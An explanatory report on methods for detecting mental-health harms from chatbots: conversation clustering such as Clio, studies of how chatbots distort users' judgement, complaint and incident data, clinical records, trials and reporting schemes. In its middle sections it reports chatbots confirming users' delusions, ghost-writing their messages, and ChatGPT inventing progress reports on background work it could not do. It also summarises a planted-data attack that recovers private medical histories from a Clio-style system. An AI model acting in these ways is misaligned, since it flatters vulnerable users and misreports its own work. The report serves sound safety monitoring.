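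Weekly figures can't measure that either. If 7,500 of the invented chatbot's users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the total over a year could be the same 7,500 people every week or 390,000 people for one week each. Because these call for quite different responses, the developer has to distinguish them by linking each user's conversations under a code, as its plan already allows, and counting how many people show the signs for the first time each week and how many still show them a month later. To track the chatbot's own behaviour in the same way, it could report the share of users who received flagged replies on five or more days in a month, with a separate figure for under-18s.

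## Search conversations for harms not on the list

Suppose the invented chatbot has started writing every message that some lonely users send to the people they are dating. No classifier will flag this, because nobody has named the behaviour yet. To find it, the developer has to start from the conversations. The developer can group them by subject and read the unusual groups, compare one set of users with another, read random samples without a checklist, and let clinicians and other experienced people test the chatbot however they choose.

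### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a grouping system that later researchers have copied, attacked and tried to improve. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it in a sentence or so, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
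2. A second model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few users, and another model removes descriptions that contain private information.
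5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones, and staff explore them on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects were known, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Even at 2024 prices, the hypothetical developer could group all 20 million of its weekly conversations for less than $10,000.

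Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because its staff knew they couldn't have anticipated every risk.

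Clio can also find errors in existing classifiers. The researchers had a model rate how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. Where the two disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

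Nearly all these successes concern people misusing Claude. A grouping algorithm needs many similar conversations. Spammers produce hundreds, but someone harmed by a chatbot may produce only one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare patterns and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

The results also depend on the question used to sort the conversations. If the question is what task the user wanted done, Clio may file a conversation that starts with algebra and ends with the user in despair under homework. The hypothetical developer should therefore run the same sample several times with different questions, such as how the user's mood changed or what the user planned to do next.

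### How the groups can mislead

Asking a model about a conversation's mood or harms is riskier than asking about its subject. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option, according to Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The model's descriptions also tend to be too negative, and may turn ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". The 94% accuracy figure does not cover questions about mood or harm, because the researchers measured it only on subjects.

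The size of a group is also unreliable. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that a tenth of Claude conversations cover several subjects. A group is best treated as a lead to investigate. Once the developer has noticed the dating messages, it can define the behaviour, build a classifier for it and measure its prevalence as usual.

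Badly worded questions are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. In early 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the same tool, renamed Anthropic Insights, to run studies they designed themselves, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read to check the answers. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked on WildChat's more casual conversations but produced misleading categories on Claude's. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a wording error.

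### The 2026 study of users' own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, turned Clio towards harm to users. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways in which a chatbot might weaken a person's judgement:

- *reality distortion*, where the chatbot supports false beliefs, for example that a user's colleagues are stalking him;
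- *value judgement distortion*, where the user hands over moral questions, such as whether her partner is a bad person;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to an ex.

A cheap model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on each category from "none" to "severe". The stronger model also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, or being vulnerable, such as during a crisis. It then described what happened in the conversations that showed any of these, and Clio grouped the descriptions. So the researchers started with broad categories and searched within them for patterns they hadn't specified.

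Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, the invented chatbot would have about 15,000 such conversations a week. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% for software development.

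These figures cover conversations that could harm someone. Signs of actual harm were less common. Users adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and took actions that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to say "it wasn't me". People who regret a message don't usually tell the chatbot, so the researchers consider these rates a lower bound.

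The groups supplied detail that ratings could not. In one, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. A developer with only the rate of action distortion wouldn't know to look at dating. In another group, the researchers' classifier was meant to find users who called Claude "Master", but it also picked up users who made Claude call *them* "Master". The researchers noticed this pattern only because of the classifier's mistake, which is a good reason to search outside the categories as well.

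The screening step missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations, and the ratings are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see how anyone changed over weeks.

To look for a trend, they applied the same ratings to over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New models and a change in who left ratings may each have contributed, but the data can't separate their effects.

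### OpenAI's search through users' reactions

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. A method that OpenAI described the same month might miss such conversations, because it looks for ones in which the user's mood got worse. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models find these conversations in ChatGPT usage, work out whether ChatGPT had done something to cause the change, and group their diagnoses by theme.

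Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The problems varied, and few people would have listed them all in advance. ChatGPT told one user it was working in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while he waited for hours. In another conversation, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer, and the repetition made a harmless offer maddening. As a check, Sheahan compared models without telling the judges what to expect, and the judges found known differences, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone.

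The method works well for failures that annoy people, but it will probably miss a man who grows happier as the chatbot agrees that he is a prophet. Sharma and colleagues found groups of such cases, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. The invented developer could catch some of these cases by also examining conversations in which the user's mood rises unusually fast, or which run far longer than usual for that user.

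### Comparing users and periods

A pattern that looks ordinary overall may stand out in one group. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly. The difference isn't itself a harm, but a developer can expect bad advice about ageing parents to affect those users more.

To compare ages, the invented developer should pool teenagers' and adults' conversations before grouping them, because groups made separately wouldn't match. It should then calculate what percentage of teenagers' conversations and what percentage of adults' fall into each group. If "rehearsing an argument with a parent" makes up 0.6% of teenagers' conversations and 0.1% of adults', somebody should read a sample of those conversations. But with 2,000 groups and the usual 5% test of significance, about 100 groups would appear to differ by chance.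 The developer should therefore check each difference on a new sample before anyone acts on it.

Words can be compared in the same way. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy with posts about companionship. "Therapist" was typical of the therapy posts. The word most typical of the companionship posts was one nobody would have listed in advance, "explicitly", which appeared 2,709 times there and 24 times in the therapy posts. A person has to read the posts to tell whether the word reflects something about companionship or just a block of text that many people pasted.

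Comparing conversations over time can show how use is changing before any harm is visible. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the average participant's share of exchanges in which ChatGPT acted as a companion rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. Role-play and mental health were the main subjects. Asking people what they use a chatbot for would miss some of this companion use. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 47.8% of participants who gave a main purpose other than companionship still had at least one companion-like conversation.

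Conversations that don't fit any category also deserve attention. When Microsoft sorted workplace prompts to its Copilot assistant by purpose, it classed about 8% as ambiguous or "other" (*AI in the Enterprise*, 2026). Most of these are probably routine, but a new kind of use would appear there first.

OpenAI Signals, the public usage statistics that OpenAI (2026) launched in February, compares age groups but excludes users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of training. That rule is reasonable for public statistics, but if the invented developer used it for safety work, it would leave out up to half a million teenagers.

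### Reading and testing without a checklist

The invented developer's reviewers read 500 random conversations a week. For each one, they should write a sentence or two in their own words about what happened to the user before looking at the risk register, because reviewers who start with the register tend to see the harms it lists. Both human and model reviewers must be allowed to answer "nothing notable".

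Reading conversations at random will catch only fairly common patterns. By the rule of three, reviewers who read 6,500 conversations in a quarter have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a pattern that occurs in one conversation in about 2,200. A pattern that common would affect over 9,000 conversations a week. The reviewers would take an average of 38 years to find an example of a fault that occurs once in a million conversations.

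Testers can look for rare situations only if they can imagine them. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies' own testers are mostly adult technical staff, who try what would occur to people like themselves. A child may see friendly conversation where a security researcher would recognise manipulation. Williams and Scurrell suggest watching different things at different ages, such as how long a teenager takes to stop a conversation and how an older person responds to claims of authority. They worry most about people over 65, because four of the paper's five risk factors are elevated at that age and few rules are written with older people in mind.

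The invented developer has promised 300 hours of outside testing before each major version. It could divide them among child psychologists, psychiatrists, youth workers, carers of people with dementia, and people who have recovered from psychosis or an eating disorder. Each tester should use the chatbot for several days with its memory switched on, because a one-hour session won't show what it is like to confide in it every night. Campos and colleagues recommend sorting the findings in stages, reviewing those that still look serious more thoroughly at each stage.

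Two teams that work separately can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose clinicians find 30 problems, engineers find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The clinicians found half of the problems the engineers found, so perhaps they found half of all problems, which would make 60 in total. The teams have found 40 between them, leaving about 20. This assumes that the clinicians are equally likely to find a problem whether or not the engineers found it. If both teams tend to miss the same problems, the true number is higher.

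### Estimating what nobody has seen

A similar calculation is possible with the reviewers' notes. Suppose they read 26,000 conversations in a year, find something worrying in 2,000, and sort those cases into kinds. Forty kinds appear only once, and 20 appear exactly twice.

Imagine removing one of the 2,000 cases at random. There is a 40 in 2,000 chance that its kind would then be missing from the rest, so that it would have come as a surprise. The next case therefore has about a

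40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%

chance of being new in kind. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With these counts, the plausible range is roughly 1% to 3%.

If one conversation in 13 contains something worrying, the invented chatbot has about 1.5 million such conversations a week. Two per cent of them, or around 31,000, would belong to kinds that no reviewer has seen, though many of these will be trivial.

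A second formula estimates how many unseen kinds there are. The statistician Anne Chao developed it in the 1980s, and ecologists use it to count species. Suppose a particular kind should turn up λ times on average in a sample of this size. The chance of missing it is about e^(−λ), the chance of seeing it once is λe^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it twice is λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected number unseen (u), seen once (s) and seen twice (d). A standard result about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then gives s² ≤ 2d × u, so

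u ≥ s² ÷ 2d = 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40.

At least 40 kinds of problem probably remain unseen. The actual number is likely higher, because 40 would be exact only if every kind were equally common, which is never true of real problems.

Both estimates assume that the cases are a random sample, that one case doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the mix of problems stays the same. A chatbot that changes every few weeks breaks the last assumption, so the developer should repeat the calculation for each major version, even though the smaller samples will make the estimates less precise.

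Both formulas also assume consistent sorting, and small errors can change the results a lot. Suppose that 20 of the kinds that appeared once are really 10 kinds that two reviewers named differently. Correcting this leaves 20 kinds that appeared once and 30 that appeared twice. The chance of a new kind falls to 1%, and the lower bound falls from 40 to 7. A second person should therefore check every one-off case before the calculation. Neither formula measures severity, so a nagging offer and a death each count as one kind.

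Neither estimate covers harms that leave no trace in the text, such as a user's withdrawal from friends she never mentions. The formulas rely on the number of kinds of harm seen once or twice, and these harms never add to that number.

### What privacy costs in rare cases

Reading intimate conversations can do harm even if nothing leaks. A teenager who thinks the company is watching may stop talking about self-harm, to the chatbot or to anyone. Developers can respond to this concern in several ways, but each makes some harms harder to find.

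With aggregation, staff see only descriptions of groups of conversations, as in Anthropic's research runs, and lose the detail that might have shown them what was wrong.

Minimum group sizes make it harder to recognise anyone from a description, but they also hide rare patterns. With a sample of 250,000 conversations and a minimum of 50 per group, a pattern has to occur in about one conversation in 5,000 to appear at all, which is 4,000 conversations a week for the invented chatbot. Faults in less-used languages are the most likely to be missed. If one conversation in a thousand is in Sindhi, the sample contains 250 of them, and a fault specific to Sindhi would have to affect a fifth of those to appear. Grouping all 20 million conversations would reveal rarer patterns, but at 150 conversations per group, somebody would have over 130,000 descriptions to look through.

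These protections don't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of artificial medical chats. Anthropic had commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers spent two weeks with real published groups and couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic replies that such an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations or what it was about, and that random sampling would include few of the planted conversations.

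Both may be right, because the attack is hard to carry out against a live product but becomes more rewarding as companies publish more. The attacker also has to see the results, so a developer that keeps its detailed groups inside a small team faces much less risk. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but hide more small patterns.

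*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but the search finds fewer topics. The system adds random noise so that including or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, built a version of Clio with this guarantee and measured how many topics survived. The topic-coverage score was 0.907 without the noise, 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Yet language models that compared the summaries rated the private ones better 62–70% of the time, so a developer that judged the summaries by quality alone wouldn't notice how many topics were missing.

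The privacy guarantee in *Urania* also covers one conversation at a time, but a single user may contribute hundreds. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that such a user can affect both the grouping and the later statistics. People who talk to a chatbot every night therefore get the weakest protection, and a search for harms that develop slowly most needs to include them.

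Restricting who can see the results loses less information. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it keeps rare cases by dropping the minimum group sizes, lets results be traced to accounts, and limits access to a small number of authorised staff. But users have to trust those staff, and a small team may include nobody who reads Sindhi or has worked with teenagers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes a stricter arrangement that OpenAI is trying with some business customers. Software looks for patterns across related interactions, and staff can't see the content. That might suit known threats such as cyberattacks, but recognising a new kind of emotional harm usually takes a person.

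Reading conversations only with users' consent could badly distort the sample. Suppose 30% of all users agree to let staff read their conversations, but only 5% of users who believe somebody is spying on them agree. Conversations from these users would then be one-sixth as common in the sample as in reality. Sharma and colleagues found Claude confirming such beliefs. A developer that read conversations only with permission would have been unlikely to see this.

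A reasonable compromise for the invented chatbot is to apply the minimum of 50 to everything that leaves the safety team, but not within the team. A few trained reviewers, including some from outside the company, would read the random sample and the smallest groups. Users could opt out of the random reading, and the developer would publish how many did, by age group, so that others could judge how much the search might be missing.

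## Collect complaints, incident reports and health evidence

Conversations are only part of the evidence. If a user of the hypothetical chatbot is hospitalized, her mother, her psychiatrist or, eventually, a court may know why. The developer relies on people like these to report the harm, but most of them have no duty to do so and can't be sure that the chatbot played a part.

### Complaints and staff concerns

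Relatives often raise the alarm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who studies chatbots and delusions, has heard from many worried users since 2023 and especially from their families, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. A man who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secret of the universe has no reason to complain about it. His relatives are the people most likely to complain, and a form that works only inside his account would shut them out. SB 1119 will require a public channel for risks to children, and the invented developer may as well open its channel to everyone.

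The complaint form should ask what happened to the person, and when, before it asks what the chatbot wrote. It should also ask about illness, drugs, bereavement and lost sleep, since any of these might explain what happened. If a mother reports harm to her adult son, the developer can't show her his conversations, but it can ask him for permission to read them.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm because it depends on how easy the complaint form is to find and what was in the news that week.

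Employees sometimes see a problem before any customer does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, points out that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal, so an employee who reveals it may have no protection. Most of the invented developer's plan goes beyond what the law requires, so the developer should promise in writing not to punish good-faith reports and let all staff write to the board's risk committee, as its reviewers already can.

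### News reports and incident databases

Journalists often find the most serious cases. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), published in *JMIR Mental Health*, researchers in Quebec screened 214 news articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. Among the articles the researchers could code for severity, 19 of 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

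These figures count articles, so they don't mean that nine in ten teenagers harmed by chatbots die. A case that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. Journalists are also less likely to cover a teenager who had two bad months and recovered, because there is no named family, defendant or set of transcripts to report on, as there is in a lawsuit. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

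The evidence in the articles was mostly chat logs or screenshots. Only one article relied mainly on police or medical records, and only 4 of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation. A complete chat log is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence of why somebody died. The developer can still use the log as a lead and look for similar exchanges in its own conversations.

Incident databases collect many of these articles, so they share the same bias, and their totals can be misleading. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of two databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from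 two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Entries can also overstate their sources. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* describes a study of Danish psychiatric records. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", but the researchers explicitly made no such causal claim. Anyone who counts entries without opening the original studies would record this one as proven harm.

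### Social media posts

People post online about harms that are too small or odd for newspapers to report. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used a language model to build their categories from Reddit posts. The model listed the concepts in each post, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged them in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. It then sorted the 20,000 most common concepts into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones, and assigned each post to the categories that fitted.

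About 8,500 posts were about grief over a lost or changed AI companion. They came in bursts, most notably in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The reaction was visible within days, much sooner than a lawsuit or medical study would have shown it.

The data are noisy, though. The model classified 45% of the posts as ordinary user frustration, sometimes alongside a more serious harm. To check the filter that had selected the posts, the researchers read 50 it had kept and 50 it had discarded. Their results imply that 15 of the 50 kept posts weren't about harm and that one of the 50 discarded posts was.

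The filter reportedly catches 97% of relevant posts, but that figure holds only if it keeps as many posts as it discards, and it discarded about nine times as many as it kept. If one in fifty of the 5.1 million discarded posts described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%. That estimate is based on a single post, so the number missed could be anywhere from a few thousand to half a million.

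The invented chatbot may be too small to have much of a following on Reddit. But the researchers say the method also works on support tickets and app-store reviews. The developer could therefore run it weekly on its own complaints and have a person review any category that isn't in the risk register.

### Patient records and surveys

A medical record can confirm that someone fell ill. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the study behind the OECD entry. The study covered 53,974 patients of one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Østergaard and two colleagues searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

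Two of the researchers assessed the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

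Thirty-eight patients out of 53,974 is 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Only 0.2% of them had a note that mentioned one. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users say they use chatbots for mental health. These surveys cover different populations, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates for people in clinical care are largely absent. Even so, the Danish notes must have missed most chatbot use, harmful or not.

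Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. There are probably many more, but the study can't show how many.

It also can't show that the chatbots made anyone ill. Delusions often involve whatever technology is around, so a patient who would once have believed that his television was sending him messages might now believe that ChatGPT is. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

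Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that clinicians take a "technological history", much as they already ask about drugs and alcohol. They would ask which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and how late at night, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it has feelings, whether it has influenced the patient's decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. If clinicians asked these questions routinely and recorded the answers, researchers could later use the records to compare patients who use chatbots heavily with those who don't.

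### What trials have found about emotional use

Records and surveys mostly show who uses chatbots. To learn how chatbots affect people, researchers can randomly assign how people use them. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

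People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may just as easily have led to the longer conversations.

Among people who spent the same time chatting, those using a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than those using a text one, but the advantage disappeared with heavy use. This comparison is not fully randomized, because voice also made people talk for longer. Adjusting for time also removes any effect voice had through those longer conversations.

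Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less over the month, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial has little bearing on a teenager who talks to a chatbot for six hours a night.

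The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people's use was fairly neutral, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The survey may have missed many of the voice mode users it was meant to reach, because OpenAI offered it only on its website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

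The invented developer should therefore study its heaviest users separately. The top 1% would be 50,000 people, but a random survey of 2,000 users would include only about 20 of them.

Later studies have reached different conclusions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial with the comparison group that the MIT study lacked. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a trial with about 90 people per group will often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, even though such a difference would matter a great deal across millions of users. It would also almost certainly miss a rare severe reaction.

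Other evidence is more worrying. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites earlier findings that companion users reported emotional support but also expressed more distress of several kinds, and that people with few offline friends are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship. The studies fairly consistently find that heavy users are worse off, but they don't establish whether the chatbot is the cause. Emotional reliance should therefore stay on the invented developer's register as a potential risk.

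### How medicines regulators turn reports into signals

Medicines regulators have worked with incomplete, voluntary reports for decades. They start with a standard form. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. These details help staff merge duplicates and count similar reports together.

The regulator then compares the number of reports with the number it would expect. Suppose it has 500 reports about one medicine, of which 20 mention liver injury. If 1% of reports about all other medicines mention liver injury, it would expect five. The result,

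20 ÷ 5 = 4,

is the *proportional reporting ratio*. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least two deserves investigation if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. A ratio of four doesn't mean that the medicine quadruples the risk, because the calculation ignores how many people took it.

Assessors then read the individual reports to judge whether the medicine caused the reaction. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the medicine, whether it ended when she stopped taking it, and whether it came back if she started again. They also look for another illness or medicine that could have caused it.

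The invented developer could use the same comparison on its complaints. Suppose that 120 of 12,000 complaints mentioned lost sleep in the six months before an update, and 60 of 2,000 did in the month after it. At the earlier rate, the developer would have expected 20, so the ratio of actual to expected complaints is three. But suppose the update also moved some buttons, and another 10,000 people complained about that. Then 60 of 12,000 complaints mention sleep, and the ratio falls to 0.5, although three times as many people a month are complaining about sleep as before the update. The developer should therefore also divide complaints about sleep by the number of users.

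### Why cause is harder to show for chatbots

A regulator usually can't calculate the number of reports per user or per hour of use, because companies keep most usage figures private. If it receives 60 reports about a chatbot, it doesn't know whether 60,000 or 60 million people were using the product.

Severe distress is also common among people who have never used a chatbot. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychotic illness each year regardless of chatbot use, 1,250 of the invented chatbot's 5 million users would do so. Many of their families would find long chatbot conversations. If the chatbot caused another 100 cases, the total would rise by 8%. Voluntary reports couldn't reveal such a rise, because one television documentary might change the number of reports by far more.

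The hardest problem is that vulnerable people may seek out chatbots. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping and spend the night talking to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. Heavy use would then come before a hospital admission even if the chatbot had no effect. Au Yeung and colleagues add that nobody has figures on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm.

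A patient's recovery without the chatbot also doesn't prove that the chatbot made her ill. A patient who goes into hospital may lose access to the chatbot and start medication on the same day, so either change could explain her recovery.

Chatbots have two advantages over medicines for tracing the cause of harm. Transcripts can show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a false belief, and whether the chatbot ever questioned it. The developer can also release an update to a random half of its users a few weeks early, provided it has no reason to think the update is worse. Each half should contain about the same share of vulnerable people, so a clear difference in surveys or health outcomes would suggest that the update caused it. This would show only whether the new version is worse than the old one, so it would miss harm that both versions cause equally.

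### A precise question and poor data

The incident-monitoring framework shows how much analysts can learn from public data alone. The analyst first writes a question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as the harm, and over what period. In the main example, the question is how many times a year chatbots respond badly when US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

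No public source has the answer, so the researchers combined several. They estimated that the number of weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these weekly numbers by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. They took the share of poor replies from OpenAI's test results, which gave about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

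| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of poor conversations grew about 1.7 times while exposure tripled, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by a little under half. (The paper misprints this division as 3/1.7 but gives the right answer.) In the framework, this pattern is called "Mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. The researchers then allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" came out at 58.6%, "Escalating" at 9.8%, and unclassifiable at 31.6%.

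The totals are probably much too high, because the 60% comes from OpenAI's hard test cases rather than ordinary conversations about suicide. The researchers argue that a trend can still be accurate despite such errors if the errors stay stable. If real failure rates were always a tenth of the test rates, the 2.4 million and the 4 million would both shrink tenfold and the trend would be the same. But nobody knows whether the error was stable. The researchers also applied OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, including the companion apps that are popular with teenagers.

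The big general assistants probably became safer per conversation while the number of bad conversations grew. "Mitigating" is a poor label for an estimated increase of 1.6 million. The researchers say that readers should always look at the label alongside the totals, and that the method won't identify new ways that harm arises.

The invented developer could use its weekly samples to answer a similar question, such as how many conversations per quarter include an under-18 mentioning self-harm and getting a reply that clinicians judge poor. It wouldn't have to guess at the number of users.

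### Proposals for a public reporting scheme

Outsiders would need to guess less if companies and the public were required, or at least able, to send reports to one place. Few rules provide for this. According to the framework's review in May 2026, California and New York require incident reports only from a handful of leading AI developers, and only about catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so one user's mental breakdown wouldn't qualify. The EU's duties cover high-risk systems and the most capable models, and nobody has to combine the reports or publish them.

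Bommasani and colleagues propose a government-run system in which developers must report certain events and users may report voluntarily. They argue that regulators could then learn about harms they hadn't thought to name. But they also recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find. These aims conflict, since a tight list written in 2024 would probably have left out grief over discontinued companion chatbots.

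One solution is to define mandatory reports by outcome, such as death, hospital admission or serious self-harm, regardless of how the chatbot may have contributed. The voluntary form could accept reports of any kind, and staff could read a random sample of them.

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health workers report suspected side effects of medicines and problems with medical devices. They point out that clinicians see patients but not how the model works, developers have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have power but no signal to act on. Doctors' familiarity with the scheme is an advantage. A chatbot version of the form would also need to record the product, the dates and hours of use and, with the patient's consent, the transcript.

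Critics can reasonably object that such a scheme would collect mostly uninformative reports. Bommasani and colleagues accept that reviewing reports is expensive. They cite an estimate that the US system of mandatory cyber-incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years, but think its benefits probably far exceed its costs. A chatbot scheme could start much smaller, and software could sort the reports first, though people would still have to read those that fit no category.

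Publicity, such as a famous lawsuit, can also cause a surge of reports when the chatbot hasn't changed. The form should record when the harm happened as well as when the person reported it. If reports triple in October but describe events spread over the previous two years, publicity is the more likely explanation. If most of the events began within a week of an update, the update deserves a closer look. A surge that follows publicity may still include genuine cases that people hadn't previously connected with a chatbot.

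Too few reports could mislead regulators as much as too many. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as it is for some vaccine reactions. Regulators should never treat a lack of reports as evidence that a chatbot is safe.
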